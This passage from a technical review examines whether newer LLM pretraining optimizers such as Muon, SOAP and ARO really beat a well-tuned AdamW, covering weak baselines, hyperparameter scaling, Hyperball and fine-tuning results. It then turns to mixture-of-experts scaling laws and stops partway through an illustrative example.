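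The extra matrix work slows each step and can require more memory. *Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP* (2026) compares the optimizers on a 760-million-parameter model. SOAP needed 4.5 times as much memory for its running averages as AdamW, and each step took 2.3 times as long. Muon keeps only one running average, so it needed half as much memory for averages as AdamW, and its steps took about 15% longer than AdamW's.

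### Three phases of tuning

Wen and colleagues trained models with 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters, all based on Meta's Llama 2 architecture. The training data was mostly web text, with some code and mathematics, and ranged from 1x to 8x Chinchilla. They judged each optimizer by its final validation loss.

In the first phase, the researchers started from settings close to those in each optimizer's original paper and varied one hyperparameter at a time. For AdamW, these included the learning rate, weight decay, batch size and warmup length. They kept a change if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated the search until no change did. They did this for the three smaller models at 1x Chinchilla, and for the smallest model also at 2x, 4x and 8x.

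In one example, two routine adjustments to AdamW lowered the loss almost as much as switching from the tuned AdamW to Muon. At 300 million parameters and 1x Chinchilla, doubling the warmup from 1,000 to 2,000 steps and halving the batch size lowered AdamW's loss by 0.035, from 3.298 to 3.263. In the same setting, Muon's final loss was 0.040 below that of the tuned AdamW.

The search took too much compute to repeat at every setting, so the second phase covered only the hyperparameters whose best value changed with model size or data. These were the learning rate, warmup, weight decay and batch size for AdamW, and only the learning rate for Muon. Retuning them for the 300- and 520-million-parameter models at 2x, 4x and 8x brought the total to twelve tuned settings per optimizer.

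For the 1.2-billion-parameter model, the third phase predicted good values instead of searching for them. Wen and colleagues fitted the best value h of each remaining hyperparameter with the formula

h(N, D) = α·N^(−A)·D^(−B) + β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. They checked the formula with one full search, for AdamW at 1x Chinchilla, and the predicted settings came within 0.003 of the best loss they found.

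To convert losses into compute-equivalent gains, Wen and colleagues fitted a curve, L(D) = α·D^(−B) + β, to AdamW's final losses at each model size and used it to calculate how many tokens AdamW would need to match each rival. These gains are measured in tokens and exclude the rivals' extra time per step, which Wen and colleagues put at under 10% in a good implementation.

### Why the original speedups were too high

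Many of the papers that claimed a 2x speedup used similar AdamW baselines, with settings from the GPT-3 recipe and a peak learning rate of 0.0006 for a model of about 100 million parameters. Wen and colleagues sped up AdamW itself by up to 2x by changing only the learning rate. Their best learning rate for the 130-million-parameter model was 0.008, about 13 times as high. The original SOAP paper, one of the few that tuned the baseline separately, claimed a 1.4x speedup. Wen and colleagues measured 1.2x to 1.3x for SOAP on their 300- and 520-million-parameter models.

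Giving both optimizers the same settings doesn't make the comparison fair, because their best settings differ. Lion worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6, against 0.1 for AdamW. Small tuning errors matter too. For the 520-million-parameter model at 8x Chinchilla, doubling SOAP's learning rate raised its loss from 2.899 to 2.906, which erased its lead over MARS, a variant of AdamW that corrects for noise in the gradient.

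Published estimates of Muon's efficiency gain vary widely for similar reasons. An early speed contest on a small model found a 1.3x gain, while the Kimi developers later reported 2x. Wen and colleagues point out that the Kimi comparison used a low learning rate for AdamW, and that part of it compared models before their learning rates had finished decaying. They also cite *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) as independent evidence of a token saving of only 1.1x to 1.2x.

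Comparing optimizers before the learning rate has finished decaying is unreliable because their loss curves can cross, sometimes more than once, as the rate falls. Changing only the weight decay can make an optimizer improve faster at first and then level off.

Sophia is an unusual case, because its inventors did tune AdamW's learning rate. Wen and colleagues trace the 2x speedup to data-loading software that didn't fully shuffle the training data, so the examples on each machine were correlated. Training became unstable at high learning rates, and the best rate for AdamW was much lower than it would have been with full shuffling. The lower quality of the dataset may also have contributed. With full shuffling, AdamW could use a higher rate, and Sophia had no significant advantage on models below 500 million parameters. It was slightly worse than AdamW in the smallest runs and slightly better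 in the larger ones.

Weak baselines also explain an earlier result. LARS and LAMB are optimizers that rescale the step for each layer, and their inventors presented them for training with very large batches. In *A Large Batch Optimizer Reality Check*, Nado, Shallue and colleagues (2021) retuned two older optimizers for the same tasks. Nesterov momentum, a refinement of ordinary gradient descent, matched LARS on ImageNet, with a median accuracy of 75.97% for both over 50 runs. On BERT, Adam did better than LAMB at a batch size of 65,536, although LAMB's inventors had claimed that Adam couldn't keep up beyond 16,384. On ImageNet, LARS beat Nesterov momentum when both used a linear warmup but lost to it when both used a quadratic one. Nado and colleagues add that such differences in schedule matter most when the number of steps is small, so a better schedule alone can produce a gain that fades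 with longer training.

### How the gain changes with model size and data

Wen and colleagues tuned every optimizer and found no speedup over AdamW greater than about 1.4x. The variants of AdamW that treat each parameter separately gained less than 1.2x on average. The optimizers that work on whole matrices (Muon, SOAP, Kron and Scion) gained about 1.3x on models up to 520 million parameters.

The table gives final losses from their runs. The gains come from fitting their curve to AdamW's four published losses at each model size.

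| Parameters | Data (Chinchilla) | AdamW loss | Muon loss | Muon gain | SOAP gain | Kron gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130M | 1x | 3.529 | 3.464 | 1.4x | 1.2x | 1.2x |
| 130M | 8x | 3.262 | 3.240 | 1.4x | 1.4x | 1.4x |
| 300M | 1x | 3.264 | 3.224 | 1.3x | – | 1.1x |
| 300M | 8x | 3.043 | 3.032 | 1.2x | 1.2x | 1.2x |
| 520M | 1x | 3.110 | 3.073 | 1.3x | 1.2x | 1.2x |
| 520M | 8x | 2.913 | 2.900 | 1.3x | 1.3x | 1.3x |
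| 1.2B | 1x | 2.905 | 2.886 | 1.2x | 0.8x | – |
| 1.2B | 8x | 2.752 | 2.748 | 1.1x | 1.1x | – |

The decline with model size is fairly clear for Muon at 1x Chinchilla, where its lead over AdamW fell from 0.065 to 0.019. A constant gain of 1.4x would have left a lead of about 0.037 at 1.2 billion parameters, about twice the measured lead.

The 1.1x gain at 8x Chinchilla is less certain because it depends on a loss difference of 0.004, barely more than the 0.003 that Wen and colleagues ignored when tuning. An error of up to 0.003 in either direction could put the gain anywhere from 1.02x to 1.19x. Muon also didn't improve the larger model's performance on downstream tasks. Average accuracy on ten benchmarks was 67.0% with Muon and 67.2% with AdamW.

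By contrast, Wen and colleagues report that training on more data at a fixed model size increased the speedup of the matrix-based optimizers. The losses show this increase for SOAP and Kron on the smaller models, but Muon's gain stayed about level or fell. Part of the increase may come from extrapolating AdamW's loss curve beyond the longest run used to fit it. At 130 million parameters, a later AdamW run at 16x Chinchilla reached a lower loss than the curve predicts, and using that run reduces the gains at 8x Chinchilla from 1.4x to about 1.3x.

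Muon was the best optimizer at 1x Chinchilla, but SOAP and Kron had caught up by 8x. Wen and colleagues suggest that the running average of squared gradients, which SOAP has and Muon lacks, becomes more useful in long runs. They report that SOAP overtakes Muon at 16x, but its lead is too small to establish a winner. On the 130-million-parameter model, SOAP led by only 0.001 when Muon used the better of the two learning rates they tried, and its lead was no larger at 300 million parameters.

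They also fitted a scaling law to 16 runs with each of the two optimizers:

AdamW: L = 1.7324 + 21.43/N^0.1555 + 276.4/D^0.2804

Muon: L = 1.8063 + 32.75/N^0.1864 + 59.02/D^0.2074

For a model with 7 billion parameters at 1x Chinchilla, or 140 billion tokens, the formulas predict a loss of 2.571 for AdamW and 2.573 for Muon. This difference is smaller than the typical errors of the two fits, 0.003 and 0.005, so it doesn't establish that Muon loses its advantage at this size, which is still small by current standards. At 8x Chinchilla, the formulas put Muon ahead by 0.007. That prediction is no more reliable, because they underestimate Muon's loss by about as much for the 1.2-billion-parameter model at 8x. The fit is therefore compatible with a small advantage for either optimizer at 7 billion parameters.

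### A benchmark with a different ranking

Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) trained 2,900 models for a similarly ambitious study, *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, and reached a different ranking. On their largest model, with 720 million parameters, the best optimizers were AdEMAMix and MARS. AdEMAMix is AdamW with a second, much slower running average of the gradient. SOAP beat AdamW in runs up to about 1x Chinchilla, but AdamW overtook it in longer ones.

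The two studies disagree less than their rankings suggest. Wen and colleagues never tested AdEMAMix, so its first place in the other study doesn't contradict their results. The studies directly conflict over MARS, which lost to Muon and SOAP in Wen and colleagues' study but beat them in the other. Muon led MARS by only 0.006 in Wen and colleagues' runs at 520 million parameters and 8x Chinchilla.

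Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to batch size. They used batches of at least 400,000 tokens, while Semenov and colleagues mostly trained their small models on batches of 16,000 or 131,000. Smaller batches give noisier gradients, which should favor AdEMAMix and MARS because both are designed to average out noise. This explanation may be right for AdEMAMix, but it doesn't fit the MARS results. Semenov and colleagues found that MARS did poorly with the smallest batches and improved as batches grew. It ranked second at 262,000 tokens per batch, and again on the 720-million-parameter model, where batches had a million tokens.

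Differences in tuning better explain the results on larger models. Semenov and colleagues used learning rates of 0.001 to 0.002, some of them carried over from smaller models, while Wen and colleagues found that 0.004 to 0.008 generally worked best at 520 million parameters. On their 124-million-parameter model, Semenov and colleagues tried five learning rates. SOAP and a version of Muon did best at the highest, 0.002, so an even higher rate might have been better. Wen and colleagues also gave Muon a separate learning rate for the embedding layer, which converts tokens into numbers, and this improved its results.

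The length of the tuning runs also matters. Semenov and colleagues tuned each optimizer at about 1x Chinchilla and used the same settings for longer runs. When they later retuned the 124-million-parameter model for a run eight times as long, SOAP and Muon moved closer to AdEMAMix. Some of the apparent fading of SOAP and Muon with more data therefore came from using settings tuned for shorter runs.

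Their weight decay experiments are an even clearer example. Lion with a weight decay of 0.5 beat AdamW with 0.1 at every training length except the longest. But AdamW also did better in the shorter runs with a weight decay of 0.5, while 0.1 was better for most optimizers in longer runs. Comparing only Lion at 0.5 with AdamW at 0.1 would show a gain for Lion that disappears with a larger budget, even though much of that gain came from a setting that suits short runs.

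Semenov and colleagues also revisited the original comparison between SOAP and AdamW, using a 583-million-parameter model and batches of 2 million tokens. They let the learning rate decay to 1% of its peak instead of 10%, raised the weight decay and removed an extra term from the loss. AdamW then did better than SOAP even at 1x Chinchilla. Wen and colleagues also used strong learning-rate decay and standard weight decay but still found SOAP ahead at similar model sizes, so these changes alone don't determine which optimizer is better.

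### Time, batch size and larger models

All of these gains are measured in tokens, and training on fewer tokens doesn't always take less time. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) trained two very small language models, with 18 and 34 million parameters, on one graphics card. With equal data, Muon's test loss was 5% and 7% lower than AdamW's. With equal training time, AdamW did better on the smaller model and slightly better on the larger one, though the difference on the larger model was within the margin of error. Muon's updates took up more than half of the training time because each batch had only 4,096 tokens. The matrix work in an update is the same however many tokens the batch contains, so its share of the total shrinks as batches grow, which makes these timings weak evidence about large runs.

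Akhtar and colleagues also measured how much each optimizer depends on tuning. They had tried 23 combinations of settings for each optimizer and task. Picking one at random would have made Muon's average loss over the run 14% worse than with its best combination, and AdamW's 8% worse. With the best of ten random picks, both figures fell below 1%. A small tuning budget thus puts Muon at a disadvantage, whereas the papers that claimed 2x speedups had mostly tuned AdamW too little.

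In tests on much larger models, Muon did at least as well as AdamW. Khona and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion were active for each token, on 3 trillion tokens. When both optimizers used batches of 25 million tokens, Muon reached a lower training loss. On a model with 72 billion parameters, Muon had a lower loss even with batches twice as large as AdamW's. Its average benchmark score on that model was 4.5 points higher in coding but 3.3 points lower in mathematics. Muon generally worked better than AdamW with larger batches, which let developers spread a run over more chips and finish sooner. A gain measured in tokens at each optimizer's best batch size doesn't include that benefit.

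Khona and colleagues give no compute-equivalent gain. Following the developers of Kimi, they set the learning rates so that the average update was the same size for each optimizer, rather than tuning each rate separately. Wen and colleagues found that AdamW can do better with a higher learning rate than the Kimi comparison used, so some of Muon's lead on the NVIDIA models could again come from a poorly tuned AdamW baseline.

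The decline that Wen and colleagues measured could be partly due to poor settings for AdamW's rivals. At 1.2 billion parameters and 1x Chinchilla, they ran a full search for AdamW but only one or two runs for each rival, with settings extrapolated from smaller models. SOAP's loss there was 0.035 higher than AdamW's, although it had been lower on the smaller models and was lower again at 2x Chinchilla, which suggests that the extrapolated settings were poor. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) used a different rule for adjusting the settings to model size and reports a steady speedup of about 1.4x for Muon and SOAP up to 1.4 billion parameters.

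## Optimizer speedups when settings are rescaled for larger models

Muon's speedup over AdamW may have fallen from 1.4x to 1.1x because Muon helps large models less, or because its settings were poorly suited to the larger models. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues argue for the second explanation. They note that a small tuning error can look like a large change in efficiency. If loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.05, a small percentage change in loss corresponds to about 20 times that percentage change in compute, so a 2% change in loss corresponds to a change of about 40% in compute. Their formula leaves out the irreducible loss, but including it gives a similar answer. With an irreducible loss of 1.69 and an exponent of 0.154, reducing a loss of 3.0 by 2% is equivalent to a 1.36x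 gain in compute efficiency.

An even smaller error could explain the decline. In the study by Wen, Hall and colleagues, Muon's lead in loss at 1.2 billion parameters and 1x Chinchilla was about 0.018 smaller than a constant 1.4x gain would have produced, a difference of only 0.6% of the loss.

### How the best settings change with width

Hyperparameter transfer means tuning a small model thoroughly and then using a fixed rule to convert its settings for a large one. The best-known rule is the maximal update parameterization, or μP. It is designed so that each training step changes a layer's output by about the same amount regardless of the layer's width, which is the number of values it handles at once.

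With AdamW, this requires a lower learning rate in wider models. Each output of a layer is a weighted sum of its inputs. AdamW changes every weight by roughly the learning rate η, and these changes tend to correlate with the inputs, so their effects on the output add up. Suppose all inputs have size 1 and η is 0.001. One step can then change an output by about 0.5 in a layer with 512 inputs and by about 2 in a layer with 2,048. Dividing the learning rate by four in the wider layer makes the two changes equal, so η should be proportional to 1/width.

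With Muon, the learning rate η can stay the same as width grows if the matrices are square, and should be proportional to √(outputs/inputs) for other shapes. All the singular values of Muon's step are close to η, so the step changes the output by about η times the size of the input, whatever the width. SOAP follows the same rule if it treats each matrix as a whole. But developers often divide large matrices into fixed-size blocks to save computation, and SOAP's learning rate should then fall as 1/width, like AdamW's.

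Weight decay has to change too. At each step, both optimizers usually shrink the weights by a fraction ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight-decay setting. Qiu and colleagues found that the best value of this fraction falls roughly as 1/width for every optimizer they tested. With AdamW, λ can stay constant because η already falls as 1/width. With Muon, η stays constant, so λ has to fall instead. Using λ = 0.1 for both optimizers at every size would therefore disadvantage Muon more as models grow. Wen, Hall and colleagues had retuned only Muon's learning rate for larger models.

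The theory behind μP describes infinitely wide networks trained for a fixed number of steps, and real models differ in both respects. Under μP, the best learning rate still changed with width for SOAP and for some versions of Shampoo, the older optimizer on which SOAP is based. Using blocks of a fixed size largely removed this dependence. Qiu and colleagues also cite a larger study of Adam in which μP set the learning rate considerably too high, and they advise more careful tests when width changes by more than a factor of ten.

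### A steady 1.4x with rescaled settings

Qiu and colleagues tested the rescaled settings on models that they count as having 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, with the same widths and depths as those used by Wen, Hall and colleagues. They tuned each optimizer, including AdamW, extensively on the smallest model, then applied μP and the 1/width rule for weight decay to the larger ones. Muon, SOAP and Shampoo all showed speedups of about 1.4x over AdamW at every size.

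When they kept the learning rate and weight decay constant instead, the speedups disappeared quickly as the models grew. Scaling both settings as 1/width, which works well for AdamW, reduced Muon's speedup on the largest model to below 1.1x. Using AdamW's scaling rule for Muon can therefore produce a decline at least as large as the one in the earlier study.

Poor tuning of AdamW is unlikely to explain the steady 1.4x speedup. Qiu and colleagues doubled and halved the learning rate and weight decay of all four optimizers on the larger models, and no change improved the loss. Wen, Hall and colleagues had too few runs at their largest size to check Muon's settings this way.

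The experiment is narrower than the one it challenges, though. All the main runs used 20 tokens per parameter (1x Chinchilla). At that ratio, the earlier study measured a 1.2x gain for Muon on its largest model. Its lower figure of 1.1x came from runs with eight times as much data, which Qiu and colleagues did not repeat. They also used smaller batches, about 131,000 tokens compared with at least 400,000 in the earlier study. They expect this to understate the gain, since Muon and SOAP do relatively better with large batches. Their compute count includes only the forward and backward passes, not the extra work in each optimizer's update.

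Comparing the optimizers at the same ratio of data to parameters may also understate Muon's gain slightly. Qiu and colleagues found that the best ratio for a fixed amount of compute was 9.6 tokens per parameter with AdamW and 7.4 with Muon. At 20 tokens per parameter, Muon was therefore further from its best ratio than AdamW.

### Hyperball

Three of the four people who measured the decline have since proposed a remedy. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) replace weight decay with Hyperball, a method that keeps the overall size of each weight matrix constant.

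Their reasoning starts from what weight decay does in a modern language model. The usual update is

W ← (1 − ηλ)·W − η·u

where u is the step that the optimizer proposes. Many layers rescale their signals to a standard size, so multiplying a weight matrix by a constant hardly changes the model's predictions. What matters is the matrix's direction, if all its entries are treated as one long vector. A step of a given length turns a long vector less than a short one, so the length R of the weight vector affects how fast the layer learns.

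Weight decay controls that length indirectly. If successive steps are roughly independent and u has length U, each step adds about η²U² to the squared length, while the decay removes about 2ηλR². The two balance when R² = ηU²/(2λ), and each step then turns the matrix by an angle of about

ηU/R = √(2ηλ).

The full analysis adds a correction for momentum, but the angle still depends on η and λ mainly through their product. In one test, an AdamW run with η = 0.002 and λ = 0.2 had almost the same loss curve as one with η = 0.004 and λ = 0.1, even though the tracked attention matrices were about twice as large in the second run. The product ηλ is also the fraction that Qiu and colleagues had to reduce in wider models.

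Hyperball directly sets the angle by which each step turns a weight matrix. It records the matrix's initial length R, scales the optimizer's proposed step to length ηR, where η is the learning rate, takes the step, and rescales the matrix to length R. A learning rate of 0.01 therefore turns the matrix by about 0.01 radians, or half a degree. The method works with Adam, Muon or another optimizer, and applies to the attention and feed-forward matrices. With Hyperball, the best learning rate varied by a factor of only about 1.4 across widths from 128 to 2,048 and depths from 4 to 512 layers, compared with a factor of 2 to 4 with weight decay. The learning rates tested were a factor of 1.4 apart, so the search could not have detected a smaller change.

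On models with 1.2 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball had a speedup of 1.2x to 1.3x over AdamW, compared with about 1.1x for Muon with weight decay. The Hyperball speedup grew as training data increased from 1x to 8x the Chinchilla-optimal amount. The abstract describes it as a gain over "weight decay baselines", but both speedups are calculated against AdamW's scaling law, so the improvement over Muon with weight decay is only about 1.1x to 1.2x.

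Hyperball also helps Adam, which makes it harder to tell how much of the gain comes from Muon. On a public benchmark that counts the steps a small model needs to reach a set loss, Adam took 5,625 steps with weight decay and 4,875 with Hyperball. Muon took 3,325 with either. A fair test of whether Muon keeps its advantage at scale would use Hyperball with both optimizers, but the 1.2-billion-parameter results use it only with Muon.

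The largest runs trained 8-billion-parameter models on 159 billion tokens, about 1x Chinchilla. Muon with Hyperball finished with a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's, but the team chose the settings for both runs by hand. Using the constants Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, which may not suit this data, a gap of 0.04 at this size would be equivalent to a gain of about 1.8x. That is so far above the 1.2x to 1.3x measured against a tuned baseline that poor settings for AdamW probably account for some of it.

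### Muon and ARO at 8 billion parameters

In *ARO*, a Microsoft team (Gong, Zazo and colleagues, 2026) tested Muon at the same size while developing its own optimizer, adaptively rotated optimization (ARO). The team noted that Muon and SOAP both rotate the gradient onto new axes, apply a simple rule there, and rotate the result back. Muon and SOAP take the axes from the gradient alone, whereas ARO chooses axes that suit the rule it will apply.

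On a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data, ARO gained about 1.3x over AdamW and Muon gained about 1.2x. On a model with 8 billion parameters trained on roughly four times the Chinchilla-optimal amount, ARO gained 1.32x over AdamW and 1.13x over Muon. This implies that Muon gained about 1.17x over AdamW (1.32 / 1.13), close to its gain on the smaller model.

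Gong and colleagues tuned AdamW's learning rate with full-length runs on models of up to 2 billion parameters. They then matched the other optimizers' average step size to AdamW's, as Khona and colleagues did. Qiu and colleagues call this kind of matching incorrect. If AdamW's learning rate falls as 1/width, matching makes Muon's effective step shrink as 1/√width, when it should stay constant. This would put Muon at a growing disadvantage as models get larger. The 8-billion-parameter run, however, could favour Muon and ARO, because its AdamW baseline used Llama 3.1 8B's learning rate without any search.

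Gong and colleagues probably underestimate ARO's speedup. They measure when ARO reaches AdamW's final loss. AdamW has finished its learning-rate decay at that loss, but ARO is only partway through its own, so a shorter ARO run with a complete decay would have reached the loss sooner. This is the half-decayed baseline error in reverse. They prefer this method because they think letting the faster optimizer decay earlier rewards its early lead. However, a compute-equivalent gain requires both runs to finish their decay.

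The evidence that ARO's gain persists with more data is weaker, because it comes from points along single runs, before the learning rate had finished decaying for either optimizer. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the speedup was about 1.5x a quarter of the way through training, fell until about the three-quarter point, and then rose again. That pattern may reflect the learning-rate schedule as much as the amount of data.

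Above 1 billion parameters, estimates of Muon's gain depend heavily on how the researchers chose the settings.

| Source | Parameters | Data (Chinchilla) | Settings for Muon | Gain over AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen, Hall and colleagues | 1.2B | 1x | Extrapolated from smaller models | 1.2x |
| Wen, Hall and colleagues | 1.2B | 8x | Extrapolated from smaller models | 1.1x |
| Qiu and colleagues | 1.4B | 1x | μP, weight decay scaled as 1/width | 1.4x |
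| Qiu and colleagues | 1.4B | 1x | AdamW's scaling rule | below 1.1x |
| Wen, Dang and colleagues | 1.2B | 1x–8x | Hyperball | 1.2x–1.3x |
| Gong and colleagues | 1.5B | 1x | Step size matched to tuned AdamW | 1.2x |
| Gong and colleagues | 8B | 4x | Step size matched to untuned AdamW | about 1.17x |

### Equal data and equal time

An optimizer's gain in time equals its gain in tokens multiplied by the ratio of its throughput (tokens processed per second) to the baseline optimizer's. If Muon processes 80% as many tokens per second as AdamW, a 1.4x gain in tokens is a 1.12x gain in time.

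Akhtar and colleagues found that Muon's throughput was only 0.34 to 0.47 times AdamW's on their very small models, so Muon had to reach the same loss with less than half the data to match AdamW's training time. It did not save that much data on the language models, but on two image classifiers with 2.7 million parameters, its validation loss after equal training time was about 40% lower than AdamW's. In a single run on the larger language model, shortening Muon's calculation from five Newton–Schulz iterations to three cut training time by 22% and raised the average loss over the run by only 0.7%.

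Slow updates can also be a problem on large models. In *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) used 256 graphics processors to train models with 1.3, 4, 9 and 15 billion parameters to turn random noise into pictures that match captions. With the same number of steps, Muon had a lower validation loss than AdamW at every size. Its images also scored better on a measure that compares the statistics of generated and real pictures, where lower is better. The 4-billion-parameter model trained with Muon finished at 41.6, about level with the 9-billion-parameter model trained with AdamW, at 41.3.

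Muon's advantage did not shrink with model size, but its steps took much longer than AdamW's (1.87 times as long at 1.3 billion parameters). At all four sizes, AdamW reached intermediate losses in less time but Muon eventually reached lower ones, so AdamW is the better choice only when training time is short.

Much of this overhead comes from how the software divides the work. Each processor stores a slice of every weight matrix, which is enough for AdamW, but Muon needs whole matrices. In this implementation, every processor collected all the slices and repeated the same calculation, and the optimizer took up 41% to 45% of the time per step. Li, Han and colleagues reduced the time per step by 16% to 24% by running the full Muon update only every third step and using a faster rescaling of rows in between. The best image quality stayed about the same or improved. Gong and colleagues avoid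 the repetition by assigning each matrix to a single processor, and ARO's throughput on the 8-billion-parameter model was 3% below AdamW's. Their large batches also helped, because they spread the computation for each update over 14 million tokens.

### Results after fine-tuning

After pretraining a language model, developers usually fine-tune it before releasing it, which means training it further on examples of the tasks it should perform. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, tested whether Muon's advantage lasts through fine-tuning. They pretrained models of 30 to 600 million parameters on up to 154 billion tokens, then fine-tuned them on four datasets covering mathematics, instructions and music. The study included nearly 600 pretraining runs and 29,000 fine-tuning runs.

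Fine-tuning can teach a model a new task while making it forget some of what it knew, and a higher learning rate usually increases both the learning and the forgetting. The researchers therefore fine-tuned each pretrained model at many learning rates, measured its loss on the new task and on the kind of text used in pretraining, and compared the best combinations of the two losses that each model achieved.

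Muon consistently had lower pretraining loss than AdamW. It also gave better results after fine-tuning when there was little pretraining data, but AdamW overtook it with more data, and the larger the model, the less data this took. On StackMathQA, a collection of mathematical questions and answers, AdamW took the lead at 320 tokens per parameter for the 30-million-parameter model and at only 10 for the 600-million-parameter one. The crossover point varied between datasets, but the trend was the same. The reversal also occurred when the pretraining settings were chosen for the best results after fine-tuning instead of the lowest pretraining loss.

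Li, Gai and colleagues base their explanation on how easily a small disturbance can change a model's predictions. A language model scores every possible next token. For each prediction, they subtract the average score of the wrong tokens from the score of the correct one, then divide by the standard deviation of the wrong scores. If the correct token scores 10 and the wrong ones average 2 with a standard deviation of 2, the ratio is 4. Doubling the standard deviation halves the ratio and makes a small change more likely to push a wrong token above the correct one. In the models with 30 to 100 million parameters, Muon produced a higher ratio than AdamW when there was little pretraining data and a lower one when there was a lot. The researchers also prove a similar trend mathematically, but only for a single training step of a much simpler model, with plain gradient descent in place of AdamW.

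If the trend continued, AdamW would be the better choice for nearly every large language model, because almost all train on more than 10 tokens per parameter. But that is a long extrapolation from 600 million parameters, and commercial models go through far more extensive training after pretraining than fine-tuning on one dataset. Part of the trend comes from Muon's lead in pretraining loss shrinking as the models grew, and a smaller gap in loss does not necessarily mean a smaller speedup. The greater forgetting is a separate problem that a compute-equivalent gain based on pretraining loss doesn't capture.

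### Muon in trillion-parameter models

Some developers have already used Muon for very large models. Li, Gai and colleagues list Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 among the models pretrained with Muon or a variant of it, and Qiu and colleagues cite its success in training trillion-parameter models.

These models are good evidence that Muon can run reliably at that size. An optimizer that is stable in a smaller model can fail in a larger one. Khona and colleagues found that the standard version of SOAP caused only temporary oscillations in a model with 621 million parameters but made training diverge in one with 8 billion. The instability arose because SOAP updated its axes only every ten steps and left out the latest gradient when it did. Updating them at every step with the latest gradient solved the problem.

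However, adoption does not measure a speedup. Measuring one would require training the same model again on the same data with a well-tuned AdamW, which would roughly double the compute needed. A developer who already prefers Muon has little reason to do this. The choice of Muon may also have little to do with loss per unit of compute, since Muon needs less memory than AdamW and works better with very large batches.

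In NVIDIA tests that come closer to a direct comparison, Khona and colleagues trained the same models with both Muon and AdamW. With equal batch sizes, the 30-billion-parameter model scored 73.7% with Muon and 73.4% with AdamW on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Its average coding score was 62.2% with either optimizer, and its average mathematics score was 82.5% with Muon and 79.7% with AdamW. But the largest of these runs used about 5 × 10^22 FLOPs, less than a tenth of what Gopher took, and the team did not tune AdamW separately. A developer deciding how to train a trillion-parameter model has to extrapolate from comparisons like these, so that decision is not further evidence of a speedup.

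## Mixture-of-experts models and the effect of a fixed training length

A mixture-of-experts model saves compute by passing each token through only a small part of the network. *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (Clark, de las Casas et al., 2022) measured the advantage over standard dense models and predicted that it would end once models became large enough. *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski, Ludziejewski et al., 2024) predicted that it would keep growing. An important difference is that Clark and colleagues trained models of every size on the same number of tokens. Later studies mostly support the growing advantage, unless the model has to fit into a fixed amount of memory.

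### How a mixture-of-experts model works

In each layer of a standard language model, attention moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the feed-forward network with many networks, called experts, and adds a small router that scores every expert for the current token. Only the experts with the highest scores process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs. A router may send most tokens to the same few experts, so developers usually add a penalty for uneven use to the loss.

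*Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical example, Ant Group's Ling-mini-beta. Its router picks 12 of 384 experts for each token, and one more expert processes every token. The model has 17.5 billion parameters, but only 0.85 billion are active for any one token. Training it therefore takes about as much compute per token as training a dense model with 0.85 billion parameters, though the hardware still has to store all 17.5 billion. The result of a comparison with a dense model depends on whether the two are matched on compute, data or memory.

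### The predicted end of the advantage

Clark and colleagues trained 168 models with 15 million to 1.3 billion active parameters and up to 512 experts per routed layer. They tested three kinds of router, each of which sent each token to one expert. Every model trained on 130 billion tokens. A mixture-of-experts model and a dense model with the same number of active parameters therefore used the same data and almost the same compute, but the mixture-of-experts model needed more memory.

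Mixtures had a lower loss than dense models at every size. The losses fitted the formula

log L = a·log N + b·log E + c·log N·log E + d

where N is the number of active parameters and E the number of experts, adjusted because the benefit levels off at very high counts. The formula's interaction term, c·log N·log E, lets the benefit of experts depend on model size. The effect of log E on the loss is b + c·log N. Since b is negative and c positive, experts help less as the model grows.

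With the best router, the slopes fitted at each model size imply that 64 experts lowered the loss by about 14% at 15 million active parameters and 8% at 1.3 billion. On the dense models' scaling curve, those reductions correspond to compute-equivalent gains of roughly 6.5x and 2.8x.

The benefit reaches zero when log N = −b/c. Clark and colleagues calculated this cutoff as 937 billion active parameters for the best router and 85 and 83 billion for the other two. These estimates are very uncertain. For the router trained by reinforcement learning, the published coefficients, rounded to three decimals, give 32 billion instead of 85 billion. Clark and colleagues warned that changing b by 0.01 could move that cutoff to 9 billion. They also trained a mixture with 7 billion active parameters, which still clearly outperformed its dense counterpart. They expected the cutoff to rise with more training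 tokens.

### Letting the training length vary

Krajewski and colleagues varied the number of training tokens from 16 to 130 billion, in more than 100 runs. Their mixtures had 3 to 85 million active parameters and up to 3.7 billion in total. They also varied granularity, G, which means splitting each expert into G smaller ones and sending each token to G times as many. This leaves the active parameters unchanged but gives the router more combinations to choose from. They fitted these formulas:

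Mixture: L = 0.47 + (18.1 + 2.1/G^0.58)/N^0.115 + 30.8/D^0.147

Dense: L = 0.47 + 16.3/N^0.126 + 26.7/D^0.127

Here N counts all parameters outside the embedding layers, active or not, and D is the number of training tokens. Krajewski and colleagues then chose the best model size, training length and granularity for each compute budget. The mixture's gain over a dense model was 20x at 10^20 FLOPs and more than 40x beyond 10^25. Both models had the same compute budget, including the router's compute, but not the same data or memory. A mixture with their usual 64-fold expansion stores about 43 times as many parameters as it uses for each token.

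They explained the earlier prediction by arguing that mixtures need longer training to be competitive. If models grow while the number of training tokens stays fixed, both kinds end up with far too little training, and the dense model eventually outperforms the mixture.

### How a fixed training length can hide a lasting gain

An invented example shows how this could happen. Let n be the number of active parameters in billions and t the number of training tokens in units of 20 billion. Both models have the same irreducible loss, and their reducible losses are

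Dense: 0.50/n^0.3 + 0.40/t^0.3

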